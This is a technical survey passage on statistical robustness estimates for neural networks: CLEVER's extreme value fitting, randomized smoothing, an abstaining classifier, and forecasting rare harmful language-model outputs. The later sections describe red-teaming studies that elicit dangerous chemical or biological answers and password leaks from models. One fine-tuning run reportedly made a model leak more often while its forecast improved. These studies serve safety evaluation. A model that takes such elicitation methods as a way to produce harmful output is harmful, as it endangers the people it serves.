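Likelihood theory gives the standard error of the location for any shape c above 2. The following table uses the earlier example, in which the probability of coming within e of the endpoint is (e/L)^c, with 500 batches of 1,024 points. The last column assumes the fitted location equals L.

| Shape c | Standard error | Margin for 97.5% confidence | Score after the margin, as share of the exact Lipschitz bound |
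|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8% of L | 5.5% of L | 95% |
| 10 | 14% | 27% | 79% |
| 20 | 41% | 81% | 55% |

The normal approximation is already rough for a shape parameter of 20. For an MNIST network whose gradient norm has a single smooth peak at the centre of an ℓ2 ball, the shape parameter is 392. The standard error is then about 12 times the drop in the gradient norm from the centre of the ball to its surface. If that drop is half of L, the margin reduces the score to about 8% of the exact bound.

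Knowing the shape parameter in advance helps, but not enough to give a useful guarantee. De Carvalho's confidence interval for a function's minimum, which also works for a maximum, sets the shape parameter from the number of variables. With 784 variables, the 90% interval is about 3,700 times as long as the gap between the two largest sampled values. That gap would typically be 0.0025D for 512,000 points, so the interval would be about 9D long.

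These calculations need changes before they can be applied to the published software. The original program penalizes large shape parameters, which makes the fit look more precise than it is. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses overlapping batches, which make the usual standard error too small.

An untargeted score also requires more confidence in the estimate for each rival class. To be 95% confident that none of nine estimates is too low, a user can require 99.4% confidence in each, which raises the multiplier of the standard error from 1.64 to 2.54. For the 999 rivals on ImageNet, the multiplier is 3.89.

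*Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, a later paper in control theory, uses the fitted location as the Lipschitz constant, without adding a margin, in a theorem that guarantees a correct model of the system with confidence 1 − β. The theorem assumes that this constant is right. If the estimate has probability η of being too low, the overall confidence could be as low as 1 − β − η, and the method provides no value for η.

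*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* states that the estimate must not be lower than the true constant, but it recommends using the fitted location with no added margin. Its experiments show that a large margin can make the algorithm miss most of the region in which the system can operate safely. In one task, where the true constant was 1.73, the algorithm found the whole region with a value of 1.90 but only 1% of it with 2.00.

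### What the sample shows without assumptions

One guarantee needs no extreme value theory. Let M be the largest of n independently sampled gradient norms, and choose a small fraction e. If more than a fraction e of the ball has gradient norms above M, then all n points missed the steepest fraction e of the ball. The probability of this is at most (1 − e)ⁿ. So with confidence

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ,

at most a fraction e of the ball is steeper than M. This holds for every network, including ReLU networks.

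For 99.9% confidence, e is about 6.9/n. The published settings use n = 512,000, which gives e = 1.35 × 10⁻⁵. The same guarantee holds for the fitted location, which is always above M. Only independent points count toward n, so with the toolbox's default pool of 10,240 points, e is 50 times larger, however many batches the user draws.

*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) applies a nearly identical rule to a Lipschitz constant estimated from data. It concludes that the estimate will be close to the true constant given enough data. The rule does not support this conclusion, because it limits how many points violate the estimate but not the size of the violations.

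In high dimensions, even the limit on how many points can have steeper gradients than any in the sample rules out very little, because most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. With 784 input entries, an ℓ2 ball with 98.6% of the original radius fills only 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ of the original volume. With R = 5, the guarantee would therefore still hold if every gradient within 4.9 of an MNIST image, or within 4.98 of a CIFAR-10 image, were steeper than any in the sample.

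Suppose the margin is 3 and the largest sampled gradient norm is 1. Their ratio is 3, but if the gradient norm is 30 close to the image, an adversarial example may exist at distance 0.1. A gradient attack can find it without relying on chance, because the attack's whole path can lie inside a region that random points almost never reach.

### Why no finite sample can bound a maximum

Any finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and a function can be arbitrarily steep inside a gap. A small addition to a ReLU network is enough to show this. Choose a point z near x₀ and subtract

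ReLU(t − k(|x₁ − z₁| + … + |x_d − z_d|))

from the margin. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so an MNIST network needs 1,569 extra units. The added term is zero except within an ℓ1 distance of t/k from z. If t is slightly larger than the original margin at z, then z becomes an adversarial example.

Increasing k makes the spike steeper and narrower. For a large enough k, all 512,000 sampled gradients are almost certainly unchanged, and so is the score. If z is at distance 0.1 from x₀, the minimum perturbation is now at most 0.1, whatever the score. The argument applies to any other method that uses only sampled values and gradients, because the spike would not change its data.

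Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, notes the same limit for noisy simulations, where the data cannot give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant unless the user samples every point. They can give a lower confidence bound, and Keslin sets out to prove that it approaches the true constant as the sample grows. CLEVER's gradients contain no such noise, so the largest sampled norm is certain to be a lower bound on L. *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) similarly cautions that further data may invalidate a conclusion based on constants chosen only from the existing data.

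A smoothness assumption can bound the gradient between sampled points. If the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, the largest gradient norm in the ball exceeds the largest in the sample, M, by at most K times the distance from the steepest point to the nearest sampled point. This bound is only tight if the sample is dense. For MNIST, at least 2⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10²³⁶, are needed to put every point of the ball within half a radius of a sampled point. K is also a maximum over the ball, so estimating it from samples has the same problem as estimating the largest gradient norm. In a ReLU network, no finite K exists because the gradient jumps.

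CLEVER relies on the reverse Weibull assumption instead of smoothness, but that assumption describes only the limit of infinitely large batches. A smoothed version of the spike can satisfy it, even though batches would have to be astronomically large before their maxima came from the spike.

The network's weights contain the information missing from the samples, because the spike requires large weights. Certified methods such as Fast-Lip take these weights into account even if no sampled point lands on the spike.

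### The probability of failure under random perturbations

Sampling is much better suited to estimating how often a random perturbation changes the prediction, which the calculation above does directly. If 512,000 random perturbations all leave the prediction unchanged, a user can be 99.9% confident that at most 1.35 in 100,000 perturbations from the same distribution would change it. This calculation requires no gradients.

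Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate this failure probability when it is very small. If the probability is one in a million, ordinary sampling would need about 100 million perturbations to find 100 failures. The paper adapts multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into more common ones. The method sets a series of thresholds and estimates the probability of passing each one, given that a sample has passed the one before (*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020). The product of these probabilities is the failure probability.

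For a classifier, the thresholds can be decreasing values of the margin. If there are six thresholds and a tenth of the perturbations that pass each one also pass the next, starting with a tenth passing the first, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A Markov chain generates new perturbations beyond each threshold, so the method doesn't rely on finding them by chance. Any failure it finds is a counterexample, but finding none is only statistical evidence that none exists.

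Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argue in *Robustness of Neural Networks* that this kind of guarantee suits many applications better than a worst-case one, because real inputs usually come from a distribution that no adversary controls. The argument is reasonable for sensor noise, but not for a system that someone has a motive to attack.

The probability can also be bounded without sampling. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from a certified method that encloses the margin between two linear functions. Let A be the weights of the lower function and μ its value at x₀. Every perturbation of ℓ∞ size up to ε is safe if μ exceeds ε‖A‖₁. For random noise that is independent across input entries, symmetric and at most ε in each entry, Hoeffding's inequality gives

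P(the rival wins) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²)).

The failure probability is at most 0.01% if μ is at least 4.3ε‖A‖₂. When all 784 weights have the same size, ‖A‖₁ is 28 times ‖A‖₂, so the worst-case threshold, ε‖A‖₁, is 6.5 times as large. The gains in practice were smaller. On ReLU networks, accepting a failure probability of 0.01% increased the certified radius by between 1.6% and 78.9%. The main obstacle seems to be that the linear bounds become looser as ε grows. On the network with the largest gain, lowering the required probability of a correct prediction from 99.99% to 5% extended the radius by only another 8%.

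The 99.99% in PROVEN is the probability that a random perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged. The bound on that probability is proved, so it does not depend on drawing a good sample. The 97.5% in Knuth and colleagues' formula is instead the probability that the sample produces a high enough estimate.

Robustness to random noise can coexist with almost no robustness to attacks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, measured both on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They also trained a model to generate noise that causes as many errors as possible. The table shows how often images that the network classifies correctly keep their class:

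| ℓ∞ radius | Uniform noise | Learned noise | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 34.9% |
| 8/255 | 99.3% | 91.0% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | 97.3% | 76.3% | 0.05% |

Wang and colleagues prove that if any noise distribution is allowed, the worst distribution gives the same result as the worst perturbation, because the distribution can return that adversarial perturbation every time. The strength of a guarantee about random noise therefore depends on how realistic the restrictions on the noise are.

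### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does turn random samples into a worst-case guarantee, but only for the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each input entry. If the original network assigns a noisy copy to the winning class with a probability of at least p, with p above one half, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

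σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed prediction.

Even if the original network's output changes abruptly, a small shift of the input barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so the class probabilities can change only at a known, limited rate. CLEVER has no such known limit and has to estimate a maximum over the whole ball, whereas with added noise the user has to estimate only a probability at x₀.

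If σ is 0.5 and the network assigns all 100,000 noisy copies of an input to the same class, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for gradients. Φ⁻¹(p) is then at least 3.8, which gives a certified radius of 1.9. The user chooses the confidence level, which does not depend on a fitted distribution or on the number of input entries.

Cohen and colleagues obtained an ImageNet classifier with a certified accuracy of 49% for perturbations with ℓ2 norm below 0.5. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same kind of certificate to measure the strength of an adversarial example, as the radius around it within which the smoothed classifier provably keeps predicting the wrong class.

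The original network may still misclassify an input well inside the certified radius, even if it classifies most noisy copies of that input correctly.

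## Which other quantities can be extrapolated instead of gradients?

Many quantities are easier to extrapolate than gradient norms. CLEVER estimates the largest gradient norm in a ball around the input. Several newer methods estimate only a value that the quantity they extrapolate rarely exceeds, which is much closer to the sampled values.

| Use | What is sampled | What is extrapolated | Main assumptions |
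|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER score | gradient norms near one input | the largest norm in the ball | reverse Weibull limit |
| Classifier that abstains | distances between training images inside the network | distances that are rarely exceeded or rarely undercut | known Lipschitz constant |
| Error of a function approximator | errors at random inputs | the largest error and the probability of large ones | bounded error with a regular tail |
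| Rare language-model behaviour | risk scores of test queries | the highest score among many more queries | straight tail, representative queries |

### A classifier that abstains

Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, add a test to a trained classifier that lets it decline to answer. Their method, SPADE, works with the latent representation h(x), the list of numbers that an inner layer of the network computes for the input x. Training images of the same class usually form a cluster there. An adversarial image may cross into the region where the network predicts another class without coming close to that class's training images. The method detects this as follows:

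1. For each training image of a class, compute the distance in the latent representation to its k-th nearest neighbour of the same class.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the distances above a threshold.
3. Set the class's limit b at the distance that the fitted distribution exceeds with probability τ.
4. For a new input, find the k-th nearest training image of the predicted class, and abstain if it is farther away than b.

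Atienza and colleagues avoid block maxima because they found that the fit was sensitive to the number and size of the blocks, which CLEVER users also have to choose.

The classifier also abstains on some unaltered images. If 10% of a class's distances exceed the threshold in step 2 and τ is 5%, it abstains on about 0.5% of new images that resemble the training images.

The theorem about adversarial inputs assumes that h is K-Lipschitz, meaning that a perturbation of size ε moves the latent representation by at most Kε. Let x* be a training image of class c, and let x be a perturbed version of it, at distance ε, that the network assigns to another class c′. Then, with probability at least 1 − τ, either the classifier abstains on x or

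ε ≥ (a − b)/K.

Here b is the limit for the predicted class c′, and a is the distance that pairs of images, one from each class, exceed with probability 1 − τ. Atienza and colleagues estimate a with a second extreme value model, fitted to the smallest distances between images of the two classes.

Suppose that a is 0.9, b is 0.3 and K is 2, which gives a bound of 0.3. An attacker who perturbs x* by 0.2 to produce x moves its representation by at most 0.4. The class-c′ image used in the test is at least 0.9 from the representation of x*, so it is at least 0.5 from that of x. This distance exceeds the limit b, so the classifier abstains. With K = 20, the bound would fall to 0.03. If a were smaller than b, there would be no useful bound.

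In their conference slides, Atienza and colleagues subtract the limit of the original class c instead of the limit of c′. This can make the bound too large, because the test in step 4 uses the limit of the predicted class.

### What the probability in the theorem refers to

The proof uses b only as the limit in the test, so the probability 1 − τ comes entirely from a. The paper's formula defines a through two images drawn at random from classes c and c′, but the proof applies it to x* and a class-c′ image chosen because it is close to x. The stated probability therefore does not follow from the formula. In CIFAR-10, for example, if τ is 5%, on average 250 of the 5,000 class-c′ training images are within distance a of x*, and a near neighbour of x is probably one of them.

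The proof can be repaired by defining *a* more strictly, so that at most a fraction τ of class-c images have any class-c′ training image closer than *a*. This definition is also closer to the paper's description of its model as a model of minimum distances. The guarantee then holds if x* is chosen at random, but not if an attacker picks the training image that is easiest to perturb.

For training images, the user can avoid the probability. Both x* and its class-c′ neighbour belong to the training set, so a program can compute the smallest distance between the two classes directly. For two CIFAR-10 classes, this requires computing 25 million distances. If a is set to this minimum and K is correct, the bound holds for every training image. Extrapolation would be more useful for new images, which the theorem as stated does not cover.

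Because a deep network's global Lipschitz constant can be very large, a second theorem replaces K with a local constant that holds within distance r of x*, for perturbations smaller than r. Finding this local constant is the same problem that CLEVER tries to solve. If a sampled estimate of it were 37% too low, as CLEVER's estimates were on average for the small MNIST networks of Jordan and Dimakis, a bound that should be 0.3 would come out as 0.48.

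The Lipschitz constant also has to apply to the representation the test uses. The published algorithm divides each representation by its length before measuring distances, which can increase the constant when the original length is small.

### Detection experiments

Atienza and colleagues tested SPADE on ResNet, VGG and Vision Transformer networks with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They compared it with five existing detectors on images from outside the training distribution and on adversarial images made with FGSM (a one-step gradient attack), PGD (its iterative version) and AutoAttack. According to the slides, SPADE was consistently second to the best existing methods on both tasks. It also performed well after the researchers discarded most of the training images used to fit the model, which saves computation because the time needed to compute all the distances grows with the square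 of the number of images.

These results show that the latent distance is a useful warning sign, but they are only indirect evidence for the theorem. The theorem covers every perturbation below the bound, including those by an attacker who knows about the test. Such an attacker would try to both change the predicted class and bring x close to that class's training images. Standard attacks only try to change the prediction, so success against them does not show how often an attack that attempts both would work.

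### The largest error of a function approximator

A neural network can also replace a slow calculation, such as pricing a financial option. Junike and Oesting use the network's errors on a test set to estimate how large its error can get. Their fitted distribution always has a finite endpoint because they estimate the endpoint before the shape.

Let y₁, y₂, … be the errors from largest to smallest, and let the threshold u be y_(k+1). The endpoint estimate comes from Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário (2014), in *A general estimator for the right endpoint*:

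x̂ = y₁ + u − A.

A is a weighted average of the k errors from y_(k+1) to y_(2k), with weights ln(1 + 1/(k + i))/ln 2 for i from 0 to k − 1. None of these errors exceeds u, so the estimate is never below the largest observed error. Junike and Oesting then estimate the shape as

γ̂ = the average of ln((x̂ − y_j)/(x̂ − u)) over the k largest errors.

Each ratio is an error's distance from the endpoint divided by the threshold's distance from it. The ratios are all below 1, so their logarithms are negative, and so is γ̂.

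For example, let the four largest errors be 10, 9, 7 and 5, with k = 2. The threshold is 7 and A is 0.585 × 7 + 0.415 × 5 = 6.17, so the estimated endpoint is 10.83. The two ratios are 0.83/3.83 and 1.83/3.83, which give γ̂ = −1.13.

Junike and Oesting prove that the shape estimate converges to the true value if the formula uses the true endpoint. In practice, the formula uses an estimated endpoint, which the proof does not cover.

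Their pricing network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons, and they used k = 270 for test sets of 100,000 contracts. Besides the probability of a large error, they estimated how far errors above the threshold exceed it on average. For the threshold of 0.33 US cents, the estimate was 0.03 cents, almost exactly the value from all 100 test sets combined. They also tried Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large error using only averages of powers of the error. It requires no assumption about the tail, but its bounds were far above the true probabilities.

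### Would the endpoint estimator improve CLEVER?

The formulas need only a list of sampled values, so a user could replace the pricing errors with gradient norms, though Junike and Oesting did not test this. Two differences between the problems make this substitution less promising than it looks.

A network's output is continuous even with ReLU units, so its error can vary continuously. But the gradient norm of a ReLU network takes only finitely many values, which violates the assumption behind the estimator.

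The shape c also depends on the number of inputs. The pricing network has five inputs, so if its error has a smooth peak inside the input region, the ellipsoid argument gives a c of 2.5, compared with 392 for the gradient norm of an MNIST network.

When the shape is large, the estimator adds little to the sample maximum, as the earlier example with endpoint 1 and shape 10 shows. The largest of 512,000 sampled values averages about 0.745. With k at 1% of the sample, a share that Junike and Oesting consider often reasonable, the endpoint estimate averages about 0.767, which is still 23% too low. For an MNIST network whose gradient norm peaks at the centre of the ball, the sample misses nearly the whole drop from the peak to the surface, and the estimator would recover less than 0.1% of that drop.

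Fraga Alves and colleagues recommend their estimator particularly for γ above −1/2. Both examples satisfy this (γ = −0.1 and γ = −0.0026), but the samples are much too small for the estimate to get close to the endpoint.

### Forecasting rare language-model behaviour

A language model that passes a test of a thousand queries may still fail on one query in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such failures from the queries that come closest to causing one. A random draw of a query takes the place of a perturbation. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to the score

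ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which has no upper limit as p approaches 1. They assume that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line for high scores, as it does in the tail of a Gumbel distribution. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in a thousand. Then −ln p halves, from 13.8 to 6.9, when the queries become ten times rarer. If it keeps halving at this rate, it will be 3.5 for one query in 10,000 and 1.7 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 3% and 18%.

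The forecast is for the worst of n random queries, so it needs no right endpoint. It also gives no protection against an attacker who searches for the worst possible query.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared each forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings of that answer.

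The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a log-normal distribution fitted to all the queries. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude. Overall, 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction.

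### When the evaluation set lacks the worst queries

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got less favourable results on real user prompts marked as toxic. Their forecasts of the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word were too low for all eleven language models they tested.

The forecast error comes from random noise, the curvature of the tail, and rare kinds of query that the evaluation set lacks. The noise usually makes the forecast too high, while the curvature can make it too high or too low. The missing kinds of query make it too low, just as CLEVER underestimates L when no sampled point falls in a steep region.

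To reduce the forecast error, they fine-tune the model on that objective, repeatedly splitting the queries into a small evaluation set and a larger deployment set. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2.

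A model can become less safe even as the forecast improves. In one run without safeguards, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block updates that would improve the forecast by raising a query's risk, or penalize increases in risk.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) focused instead on measuring p. They sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighted the results, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model. They then used 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful queries to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close.

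This check is easier than the one by Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues used the observed distribution without fitting a tail, so their method cannot predict a risk above the highest one in the evaluation set. The data also included 25 rewordings of each original query, so a random split puts versions of almost every query in both parts.

### How many extremes a shape estimate needs

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows that a small sample can easily produce a false result about the tail. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's input seemed to raise the shape parameter γ of the model's toxicity scores by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. All the pilot fits had passed a goodness-of-fit test.

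The scale of the scores also affects the fit. The toxicity scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, but fits to them gave shape parameters from 0.9 to 1.2, which a bounded score cannot have. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which are unbounded, and used a higher threshold, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0.

Zhou also calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 between two shape parameters near zero, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 1,570 values above the threshold from each sample. The number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

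By the same formula, CLEVER would need about 1.2 million gradient norms above the threshold to distinguish γ from zero on an MNIST network with a smooth peak, where γ is −0.0026. This is half the number needed to compare two samples, because zero is a fixed value. If 5% of the sampled norms exceed the threshold, the user has to compute about 24 million gradients, 47 times the published setting, just to establish that the fitted tail has an endpoint.
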